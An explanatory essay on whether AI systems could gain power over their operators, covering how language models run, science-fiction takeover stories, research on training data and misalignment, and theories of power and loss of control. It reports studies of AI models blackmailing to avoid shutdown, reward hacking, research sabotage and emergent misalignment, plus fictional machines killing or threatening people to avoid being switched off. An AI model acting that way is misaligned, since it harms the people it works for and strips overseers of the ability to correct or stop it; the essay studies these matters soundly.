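# Could an AI model become more powerful than the people who run it?

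## What a language model on a server does, and the argument that it cannot take power

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models, which run on specialised chips in data centres. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers, company heads and journalists have argued over whether such a system could become more powerful than the people who run it. Some consider this a serious danger in the next few years, while others consider it science fiction, often on the grounds that the model sits idle on a server until a request comes in, sends back some text, and stops. This description of the machinery is largely right, but it leaves out details that affect how much we can conclude from it.

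### One request, from start to finish

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, and every connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. A second round of training then fits the model to its job, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The result is a very large file of numbers. Inference means running that file on new input, which happens every time someone uses a chatbot.

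Suppose a tenant pastes a long lease into a chatbot and asks who has to pay for repairs. The company behind the chatbot usually puts instructions of its own in front of the question, on tone or on topics to avoid, and the tenant never sees them. All of this text together is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a number. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, has an example in which "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens and the reply, "Hello!", to 6. (The counts presumably take in markers that the software puts around each message.)

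Suppose the lease and the question come to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 500. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the work into two phases. In the first, prefill, the network processes all 2,000 tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, the network processes that token to produce the next one, and repeats this with each new token until it produces a special end-of-sequence token. The whole answer takes about 500 passes through the network, one for the prompt and 499 for the remaining tokens. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the decode phase of a single request cannot run in parallel because each token depends on the ones before it.

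*PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on running several models efficiently, puts the whole process in one line:

$$P(Y|X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ the answer, $T$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the weights. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, usually partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Apart from that chance, the next token depends only on what appears on the right-hand side, which has no term for last week's conversation or for what another user is typing at the same moment.

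To avoid repeating work, the server stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, distinguishes the two phases by how they use this cache: prefill fills it, and decode reads from it and adds to it. In the tenant's case, the cache has 2,000 entries after the first pass and 2,499 when the model produces the last token. Companies may keep parts of the cache for a while so that a follow-up question takes less computation, but this does not change the weights.

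*Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) explains that a model stops generating when it produces an end token or when its answer reaches a maximum length. Anthropic's guide gives an example of the second case. A programmer sends a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" and sets the limit to one token. The programmer gets back the letter C and a note that generation stopped because it reached the limit.

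After the tenant's 500th token, the chips process other people's requests. They do no computation for the tenant until the tenant writes again, whether that is ten seconds or ten months later.

Newer "reasoning" models run the same loop for longer before it stops. They write out intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before the answer, so a 500-token reply may come after thousands of tokens of working.

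### Why the chatbot seems to remember

The model's weights do not change while it runs. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, stresses that one unchanging network generates every word of every ChatGPT response. Companies do replace and retrain their models, sometimes using feedback from users, so conversations can slowly affect the weights through the developer. Fixed weights are the usual practice today, but models could be built differently. Bengio and colleagues list models that learn continuously from their users as an emerging area of development.

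Because the model doesn't change during a conversation, the earlier messages have to be sent again with each new one. Anthropic tells programmers that its interface is "stateless" and that they must supply the full history with every request. OpenAI's developer documentation calls each request "independent and stateless". So when the tenant asks a second question of 100 tokens, the network receives 2,600 tokens, made up of the lease, the first question, the first answer and the new question. It processes all of them as one document. Anthropic points out that a programmer can also write the earlier replies by hand, in which case the model continues a conversation that never took place.

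The context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account in one request, and long conversations exceed it. Google's *Manage application history* advises programmers to estimate the token count before each call and, if it is too high, to send fewer of the latest exchanges or a shorter summary. Text that the application leaves out does not affect the next answer.

Some services now do this bookkeeping themselves. Anthropic is testing a feature called message threads, which stores the conversation on the company's side so that each request carries only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI also offers stored conversations, and a user in *Responses API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, says that the service retrieves the earlier exchanges and uses them as input again. This is a user's account rather than the company's, but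 it is consistent with the rest of the design. The "memory" features of consumer chatbots work in a similar way. Software saves notes or past conversations and puts a selection back into the prompt.

Such memory is real. If a note written in March shapes an answer in October, it causally links the two, wherever it was stored in between. A model that carries nothing forward by itself can therefore carry forward a great deal when combined with a store of text.

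### What "the AI" refers to

A server usually handles requests from several people at once. *TD-Pipe* (2025) explains that a few requests are enough to keep the chips busy during prefill, when the model reads the prompt, but that decode, when it writes the reply, handles only one token per request at each step. The operator therefore has to batch many requests together to use the chips fully. As a result, different users' conversations pass through the same weights at the same time, without mixing. Large services also keep copies of the weights on many machines.

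This makes "the AI" ambiguous. It may mean the weights, one running copy, or the whole service. Philosophers have tried to distinguish the possibilities to work out where a mind would be if there were one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that David Chalmers distinguishes. A physical instance is particular hardware running the model, but successive turns of one conversation may go to different hardware. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware, but some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. *Where is the Mind?* favors the virtual instance.

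*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) gives a small example of how separate the copies are. A user tells Claude about a similar conversation with another instance in a second window, and Claude's reply describes the two instances as "two parallel instantiations of the same underlying patterns and potentials". Information about the second conversation reached the first only because the user typed it in.

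The ambiguity matters for questions of power because the weights last but do nothing until someone runs them, while a running copy acts but is gone when the answer ends. The service as a whole both lasts and acts, and it includes a good deal of ordinary software and a company's staff. It helps to distinguish a model from a system, as Bengio and colleagues do. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters, web access and connections to other programs.

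A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. Another organisation may deploy it, as when a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's model. Both count as operators here, because each runs the system or part of it and is entitled to change or stop what it runs. Users can send requests and close the chat window, but they cannot rewrite the hidden instructions, retrain the model or take it out of service. If a developer publishes the model's weights for download, anyone who runs a copy becomes the operator of that copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw it.

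### The argument in four premises

With the machinery in view, the case against takeover is easy to state.

1. The system only produces text.
2. It acts only when prompted.
3. It has no aims of its own.
4. Its operators can switch it off.

Therefore the model cannot gain power over its operators. Power here means, roughly, the ability to bring about things that the operators oppose and cannot prevent or undo without unacceptable loss. Most of this argument appears in economics writer Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) and in Newport's essay.

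Smith's main point was the first premise, that language models only talk. He listed ways humanity might die out and asked how text could cause each one. For a chatbot to start a nuclear war, he wrote, the officer with the launch codes would have to ask it whether to launch. He argued that robots do not act on prose unless someone designs them very badly, and that a language model cannot get into a banking system unless engineers connect it to one. He also considered persuasion, and thought that a chatbot that talked people into harmful acts would be noticed early, after some lesser harm. The premise is correct for a plain chatbot. Its output is text on a screen, which can have further effects only through a reader, who is free to ignore it.

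The argument is stronger if it keeps this premise separate from a claim people often draw from it, that a model "just predicts the next word" and so cannot do anything clever enough to be dangerous. That conclusion does not follow, because producing one token at a time does not show how much computation goes into each token. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* classes the phrase with claims that are rarely false and always misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains why by comparing the model to a child, who learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Nobody infers from this that the child cannot add.

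Smith and Newport agree on the second premise. Smith wrote that the machines of science fiction think all the time and can decide to act, while a language model computes only when a human asks for something. Leaving one running would be expensive, and he could not see what it would do except produce more text. Newport says that a deployed model has no spontaneous or ongoing computation. This is exactly right for the tenant's chatbot, which does no computation between requests and so cannot form a plan then. But while a human starts every exchange with a chatbot, the underlying model can also run on requests sent by any program.

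Newport, the firmer of the two on aims, writes that a deployed model cannot want things to happen or have any notion of a desirable outcome. He is again at least partly right about the plain chatbot, because nothing in the process carries a goal over from one request to the next. If a prompt contains an objective, a user or an operator put it there, and it doesn't affect the next request unless someone sends it again. But training does leave lasting tendencies in the weights, and whether any of them count as aims is a harder question than Newport allows.

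The operators' ability to shut the model down gets less discussion, probably because it seems obvious. They control the servers, so they can refuse new requests, delete the model's files or replace it with another model. Each run also ends by itself. A plain chatbot has no way to put itself out of the operators' reach. Bengio and colleagues observe that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as setting up new computing resources or copying out model weights.

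Part of the argument's appeal is that a critic who weakens one premise must still answer the others. Showing that chatbots can persuade people, for example, weakens the first premise but leaves the other three, that the system waits for prompts, wants nothing and has an off switch. But all four describe a particular arrangement of software around a model, and Smith came to think that he had overlooked this. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, published on Noahpinion in early 2026, he held that his old post would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is a user interface. The model beneath it can also write code, including as an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps without a human request for each.

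Newport has conceded less. He wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" if the laboratories carry on as they are. He blames the experiment, saying that OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment.

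## How science fiction builds its powerful machines, compared with deployed systems

The famous machines of science fiction owe much of their power to what people had already connected to them. Noah Smith and many others contrast these machines with language models, and a chatbot does look harmless beside Skynet.

### How six machines get their power

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot". Its robots are living workers that a factory assembles from artificial flesh and sells everywhere. Employers replace labourers with them, and governments buy them as soldiers. Helena, the factory director's wife, persuades a scientist to make some of the robots more human. The robots, by now armed and far more numerous than people, revolt and kill everyone except one man. The factory's commercial director blames the disaster on the number of robots, which the factory made to meet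 worldwide demand.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), mission planners let the computer HAL 9000 run a spaceship, including its doors and the life support of three crew members in hibernation. HAL reports a fault that the two astronauts who are awake cannot find. They discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips and kills four of the five crew members. The survivor gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock and pulls out HAL's memory modules by hand. The film leaves HAL's motive open. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year traces it to conflicting orders to be truthful with the crew and to hide the mission's purpose from them.

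D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Universal filmed in 1970, begins with the American president giving a computer sole command of the nuclear arsenal. The builders seal the computer, Colossus, inside the Rocky Mountains so that nobody can interfere with it. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and in the film the governments give way too late to save one of the targets. Colossus then rules mankind by threatening further launches, and justifies this as keeping the peace, which is what it was built to do.

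*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which missile crews receive a launch order they believe is real, and about a fifth of them fail to carry it out. Officials replace the crews with WOPR, a computer that simulates nuclear wars day and night. A teenager looking for video games dials into it and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR keeps playing after he hangs up, and searches for the real launch codes. The officers are afraid to unplug it, because the missile silos would launch if it shut down, as if an attack had destroyed headquarters. WOPR stops only after it plays tic-tac-toe against itself, runs through its war plans, and finds no way to win.

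*The Terminator* (1984) covers the takeover in a few lines of dialogue. A soldier from the future explains that Skynet was a defence computer, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". It became intelligent, classed all people as a threat, and started a nuclear war.

In *Her* (2013), the gentlest of the six, an operating system's power over its user consists mostly of his attachment to it. Theodore, a lonely man, buys the system, which calls itself Samantha, and lets it read his mail and files on the first day. Samantha sorts the mail, sends his letters to a publisher without asking, and becomes his girlfriend. He later learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same moment and is in love with 641 of them. In the end she leaves with all the other operating systems.

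| | Runs continuously? | One individual? | Learns while running? | What it controls | Who gave it control | Where its aims come from | Can people switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in *R.U.R.* | Yes | No, a huge number of separate workers | Yes | Factories and weapons | Employers and governments | Orders, later a wish to rule | Singly at first, not after the revolt |
| HAL 9000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A spaceship and its life support | Mission planners | Mission orders, later fear of disconnection | Yes, by hand, after four deaths |
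| Colossus | Yes | Yes, until it joins its Soviet counterpart | Yes | Nuclear missiles | The president | An order to prevent war | No, by design |
| WOPR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nuclear missiles | Military officials | The rules of a game | Not safely, since silence triggers a launch |
| Skynet | Yes | Yes | Yes | The defence network | The military | Self-defence | No |
| Samantha | Yes | One self in thousands of conversations | Yes | A user's mail and files | The user | Curiosity and love | Nobody in the film tries |
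| Chatbot, 2026 | No, only during a request | No, one set of weights serves many separate conversations | No, though saved notes can re-enter the prompt | Nothing directly | Nobody | Training and the prompt | Yes |
| Agent, 2026 | In effect, while software keeps calling the model | Not necessarily, many copies can run at once | The weights usually stay fixed, but notes and files carry over | Whatever people connect, such as files, a browser or a payment account | Operators and users | Training and the task in the prompt | Usually, by stopping the software |

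Most of these stories give the machine a single lasting self and a recognizably human motive. HAL tells the astronaut who is dismantling it that it is afraid. Radius, one of Čapek's robots, says he wants to be master over people. Deployed systems need not have either trait, and a chatbot does not carry a grievance from one conversation to another.

In *WarGames*, however, the computer WOPR bears nobody any ill will, and commentators in 2026 have cited the film to deny that real agents "go rogue". WOPR's aim comes from its programming and a teenager's typed request, much as an agent's aim comes from its training and its prompt. Even the menacing Colossus carries out a version of its instructions. Pointing out that a language model has no humanlike self therefore rebuts the comparison with Skynet, but not the one with WOPR.

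In five of the six works, people hand over the controls before anything goes wrong, though *Her* fits less well because Theodore hands over only his mail and, gradually, his affections. The exception is Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), whose robot, Ava, begins as a prisoner in a research compound and escapes by persuading a visiting programmer to change how the doors lock. The handovers need no exotic technology, since a government could have wired an ordinary computer to its missile silos in 1983. The officials who give Colossus and WOPR control of missiles have sensible reasons, because human crews hesitate and an arsenal that an enemy can disable does not deter anyone. Those reasons also explain why neither machine has a usable off switch.

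This pattern is poor evidence of what real governments and companies would do. A film about a dangerous machine has to give the machine some power, and having a foolish official grant it is a quick way to do that.

### Whether the stories mislead

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed about 300 works for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) and sorted the material into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of dominating others through AI is paired with the fear of an uprising. Colossus and Skynet fit this pair well, since both began as weapons against a foreign enemy. Cave and Dihal also contributed to a Royal Society report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). The report objected that popular English-language stories dwell on humanlike machines and extreme outcomes, which can draw public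 debate away from what the technology is doing.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the stories misplace the danger. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he compared the imagined superintelligence that wrecks the world for the sake of one goal with a company that pursues growth at any cost. He argues that technology executives find such a machine easy to believe in because it behaves as their own firms do. This is a good explanation of the story's appeal, but it does not show that the story is false. If companies already behave this way, their choices about what to connect to a machine deserve more attention.

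Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, finds the plot incoherent. She argued in a 2019 *New York Times* essay that a machine could hardly be clever enough to outwit humanity yet lack the common sense to understand what people wanted. This is a stronger objection to Colossus than to WOPR, which is good at war games and guessing codes but understands very little else. In her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Mitchell worries instead that people will give AI systems too much autonomy without understanding their limitations, which is roughly the mistake the officials make in *WarGames*.

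That film may also have been the most useful. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into military computers like that. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. He learned from the film to ask which systems were connected to each other, though he learned nothing from it about machine minds.

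### Whether stories about hostile AI make models hostile

Stories might also matter more directly, because language models train on them. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains the worry in terms of roleplay. A model continues its prompt in the way that best fits its training text, so if the prompt resembles a story about a scheming computer, the model may play the scheming computer. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

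In pretraining, the first round of training, a model learns from text that includes the words of many characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a theory called the persona selection model, which holds that the second round, post-training, draws out and refines one of the characters the network has learned to simulate. If the theory is right, the network can still simulate the others.

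A 2025 experiment at Anthropic, described in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, gave the idea some support. Researchers wrote two sets of fake documents, one reporting that Claude constantly "reward-hacks" (exploits flaws in how a task is scored) and the other reporting that it never does. They trained Claude on one set or the other, then gave it a hard task with a tempting shortcut. The version trained on the reports of cheating cheated more, but the tendency fell sharply after any post-training that dealt with behaviour, even a simple kind.

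Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger test, training models from scratch to control their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed, including fictional characters such as HAL 9000. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action, and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one. They wrote no matching documents for some of the dilemmas, to test whether any effect would spread beyond the situations in the documents.

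| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Misaligned choices, dilemmas without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, which had no effect on the model's choices in the other dilemmas. Part of the gap remained after post-training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, although bad examples did cause lasting harm when Tice and colleagues added them only late in pretraining.

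These results are decent evidence that text about AI shapes a small model's answers. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of novels, because the filter removed news and research along with fiction, and the synthetic documents mixed science fiction passages with papers and lecture transcripts. Answering a multiple-choice dilemma is also very different from acting as an agent with tools.

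The claim that AI models learn bad behavior from science fiction became famous through a blackmail test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the test. Claude Opus 4 monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge, and learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, that model resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. In May 2026 Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

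In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. They think that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and that the model therefore relied on what it had learned in pretraining when it had tools and faced a dramatic situation. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the trained character was suppressing other characters.

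They also tried the opposite kind of story. Training on Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with fiction about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 percent to 19 percent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many portrayed ordinary difficult conversations. Further training did not undo the improvement. But Kutasov and colleagues got a better result without fiction, by training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

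None of this identifies the cause. Training on good stories can improve a model even if bad stories didn't cause the problem, and the researchers did not pretrain a version of Claude without the bad stories. The model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, many of which include threats to expose an affair. The news site Silicon Canals, which had reported that science fiction was a proven cause, corrected its article on 3 October 2026.

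*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four openly available models that become broadly hostile after training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice. The researchers found internal patterns of activity that drive this change, and amplifying one of them made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most strongly. Many were about villains and domination, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.

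The evidence so far favours the hypothesis, but when Vetter and colleagues trained models on lightly cleaned versions of those documents, no more than 5 percent of answers were misaligned, and many became incoherent. Another language model then wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to about 10 percent while the answers stayed mostly coherent, compared with about 4 percent when the source documents were random. The villains' content evidently had some effect, but the human-written text was not enough by itself. Because the experiment gave finished models only a short period of extra training, it cannot rule out a slower effect during pretraining.

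Researchers disagree about how much to worry that stories about AI could shape how models behave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the "many science-fiction stories involving AIs rebelling against humanity" in training data could make models rebel. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes and criticises his essay. (A "hyperstition" is an idea that comes true because people spread it.) Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real, but told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical". AI Futures Project published a scenario of an AI takeover, and people complained that it might help to cause one. The group replies that Claude behaves much more like the assistant its developers trained than like the Terminator. It expects post-training on hard tasks to matter more as companies do more of it, and to encourage a drive for success and power regardless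 of the stories in the training data.

A science fiction writer makes a similar point in a comment on Transformer's article. He argues that fictional machines resist being turned off because resisting is reasonable from their position, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work that out without having read about HAL.

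## What it would mean for an AI system to have power over its operators

In *WarGames*, the officers around the computer WOPR cannot unplug it without launching their missiles. It seems natural to say that WOPR has power over them, even though it has no wish to rule anyone. Some definitions of power allow this and others rule it out, depending on whether they require something with power to have aims of its own.

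### Making people do what they otherwise would not

The best-known definition of power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic that was going straight has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who commands drivers to keep right does not, because they would keep right anyway.

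Dahl turned the idea into a measure, which in simplified notation is:

$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w)$$

Here $w$ is something A does, $x$ is B's response, and $M$ is how much A's action raises the probability of that response. Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so $M$ is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, so $M$ is 0.98.

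$M$ can also be negative. If a father's request to mow the lawn always sends his son off swimming, the father has a perverse kind of power, since he gets the opposite of what he wants. Dahl accepted that his measure does not depend on A's intentions. A system without aims could therefore score highly if the measure applied to it, but Dahl restricted his definition to relations among people to keep the subject manageable. He acknowledged that everyday speech uses "power" more broadly.

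David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, objects that the verb "get" implies a purpose, since nobody gets a congressman to support a bill by accident. He also reports that Dahl revised the definition in 1976 to require that B's behaviour change because of A's preferences. Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes, describes people realising "their own will" even against resistance. Under these definitions, a system with no preferences or will has no power, however much damage it does.

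### Agendas, wishes and unused power

Dahl studied power in New Haven partly by looking at whose proposals succeeded. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that people also have power if they can keep a proposal from coming up. Steven Lukes later added the power to shape what others want, so that they never object. He restates all three forms in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), a dialogue with Clarissa Hayward.

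Software can do each of these things. Suppose a company uses an AI system for purchasing. If the system places an order that the managers forbade, it has openly overridden them. If it shows them only three of fifty suppliers, they make the final choice, but the system has already ruled out the other forty-seven. And if years of its recommendations have taught them to care only about price, they no longer disagree with it, so an observer would see no conflict.

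This last possibility is a problem for any definition that relies on opposition. Lukes responds by considering what people would have thought without the influence, based on their "real" interests, an idea that critics attacked as paternalist. Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that only give advice, uses a simpler reference point, what the person wanted at the outset. This avoids having to decide what is good for people, but it cannot distinguish manipulation from an honest change of mind.

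Lukes originally held that power over people always works against their interests. According to Baldwin, Lukes withdrew this claim in 2005, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. So an AI system could have power over its operators and use it for their benefit.

An AI system could also have power over its operators without using it. A network administrator who can read everyone's mail has that power even when she reads none of it. Lukes's concept of power includes power that is never exercised, as well as effects that are unintended or result from a failure to act. Oberman applies the same idea mathematically, measuring a person's power by the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, so the adviser's good behaviour does not count. An AI system's past good behaviour therefore does not prove that its operators could stop it.

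Lukes thinks power requires someone who can be held responsible, even if they did not intend the outcome. In his view, a landlord who turns away black tenants has power over them, and so does an official who carelessly lets this happen. But when a housing shortage results from thousands of uncoordinated decisions, Lukes attributes it to social structure rather than power. Hayward replies that people also create these structures and can often change them, and that those who study power should not excuse a structure because no particular person is to blame.

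Software is hardly responsible for anything, but it does produce particular decisions. In *Automatic Authorities*, Seth Lazar (2024) suggests that a system very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect people, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. If it only applies rules its owners wrote, they hold the power and the system is their tool. That changes if it learned its behaviour and works too fast, and on too large a scale, for them to control. Lazar does not think a system needs consciousness or moral responsibility to have power. He considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users, but users, unlike operators, cannot change or withdraw the system.

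### A working test

A capability is something a system can do under suitable conditions. Political theorists call this "power to", as opposed to "power over". A model that could find a flaw in a bank's software has this capability even if it has no connection to any bank. Influence is any effect on what people do, including effects they welcome or could easily resist. Authority is a recognised right to decide, which operators can give to software and take back. Control is the ability to direct something and correct it when it goes wrong. People can lose control without anyone else gaining it, as when a driver skids on ice.

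In the sense that matters for a takeover, an AI system has power over its operators in a given matter if it can bring about something they oppose and they cannot prevent or reverse it without unacceptable losses. What they oppose includes anything they would have opposed before the system changed their minds.

This test of power leaves out intention, as Dahl's original measure does. An operator who cannot stop a system is in the same position whether it is pursuing a goal, following a badly written instruction or malfunctioning. The system's aims still help predict what it will do and how hard it will resist.

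The words "at acceptable cost" are necessary because people can stop almost anything if they are prepared to lose enough. The officers in *WarGames*, for example, could physically pull the plug. Baldwin complains that writers on power have neglected costs, even though the economist John Harsanyi drew attention to them in 1962. Once costs are included, power depends partly on the operators' circumstances. The same scheduling software might have power over a hospital that cannot manage an hour without it, but not over a shop that can.

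### Five hard cases

A chess engine has superhuman ability at chess but no power over its owner. He wants to beat it and never can, but he can close the program and lose nothing except the game.

An autopilot can control an aircraft for hours, but the pilots give it that authority and can normally disconnect it at once. As long as they can, it has no power over them. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software separate from the autopilot, acting on a faulty sensor's readings, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews tried to raise it. The crews had a cut-off switch within reach, but a switch is of little use to a crew that does not understand what is going wrong. For a few minutes the software literally had power over the pilots, even though it had no aims.

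If a bank's staff lend whenever a credit-scoring model approves an applicant and never when it does not, Dahl's $M$ is 1, the highest possible value. Yet the bank may not object to any of the model's decisions, and its managers may be able to replace the model within a month. In that case the bank has power over the applicants and uses the model to exercise it. A clerk who is not allowed to overrule the model is also under the bank's power, not the model's. This changes if the bank has dismissed everyone who knew how to judge a loan, because its managers may then find that they dislike the model's decisions but cannot manage without it.

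**A trusted human adviser** is harder to place. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance, until an investigation finds that every policy first came from the head of sales. The head of sales clearly has influence, but the president could say no tomorrow. Oberman argues that being free to ignore advice is a property of a single exchange, while safety depends on the whole relationship. Someone who uses an assistant for driving directions finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, they cannot work out the route alone. He models the process like this:

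$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of behaviour that follows the advice at round $t$, $\eta$ is how strongly each message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice more than half the time within ten rounds and levels off at two-thirds.

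Oberman then works out the best strategy for an adviser rewarded for approval in each round. In one example, the best strategy never involves cultivating reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but it does in sessions of sixteen. The result assumes an idealised adviser and a very simple client, who either obeys or ignores each message and never uses it to make a better plan of their own. A real client can also ask for a second opinion. An adviser gains power over a client only when the client would lose too much by doing without the advice.

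Suppose a computer worm is copying itself from machine to machine and nobody, including its author, can remove it. The people whose computers it runs on oppose what it does and cannot prevent it, so the worm passes the test, though only for the few things it can do. Counting this as power may seem too generous, since a burst dam also does damage that nobody can reverse, and few people would say that it has power over the town below. That comparison is fair for a worm that repeats a fixed routine, but much less so for a program that can look for another way in when defenders block the first.

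The cases also show why saying only that a system "has power" is rarely useful. The flight software affected everything on board for a few minutes, while the worm affects very little but may do so for years. Lazar measures the scope of power by how much of a person's life it reaches, and separately considers how many people are subject to it. Dahl warns against adding such measures up. In his example, he can make ten students attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He sees no principled way to say which has more power. The same caution applies to an AI system that can resist its operators on one server for a weekend.

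### Power and loss of control

Researchers and governments more often use the term "loss of control", which they define in several ways. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions. The bank that cannot lend without its model is a small example of passive loss. Their report focuses on active loss, which they think would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that allows it to do so.

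Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works in search of what people mean by the term. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, only 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

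- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in damage, which they adapted from an American government threshold for national emergencies.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The other four scenarios, all of them about human extinction, belong here.

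Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes of their chart. As a result, the chart cannot distinguish a brief, severe harm from a lasting, mild one that does the same damage.

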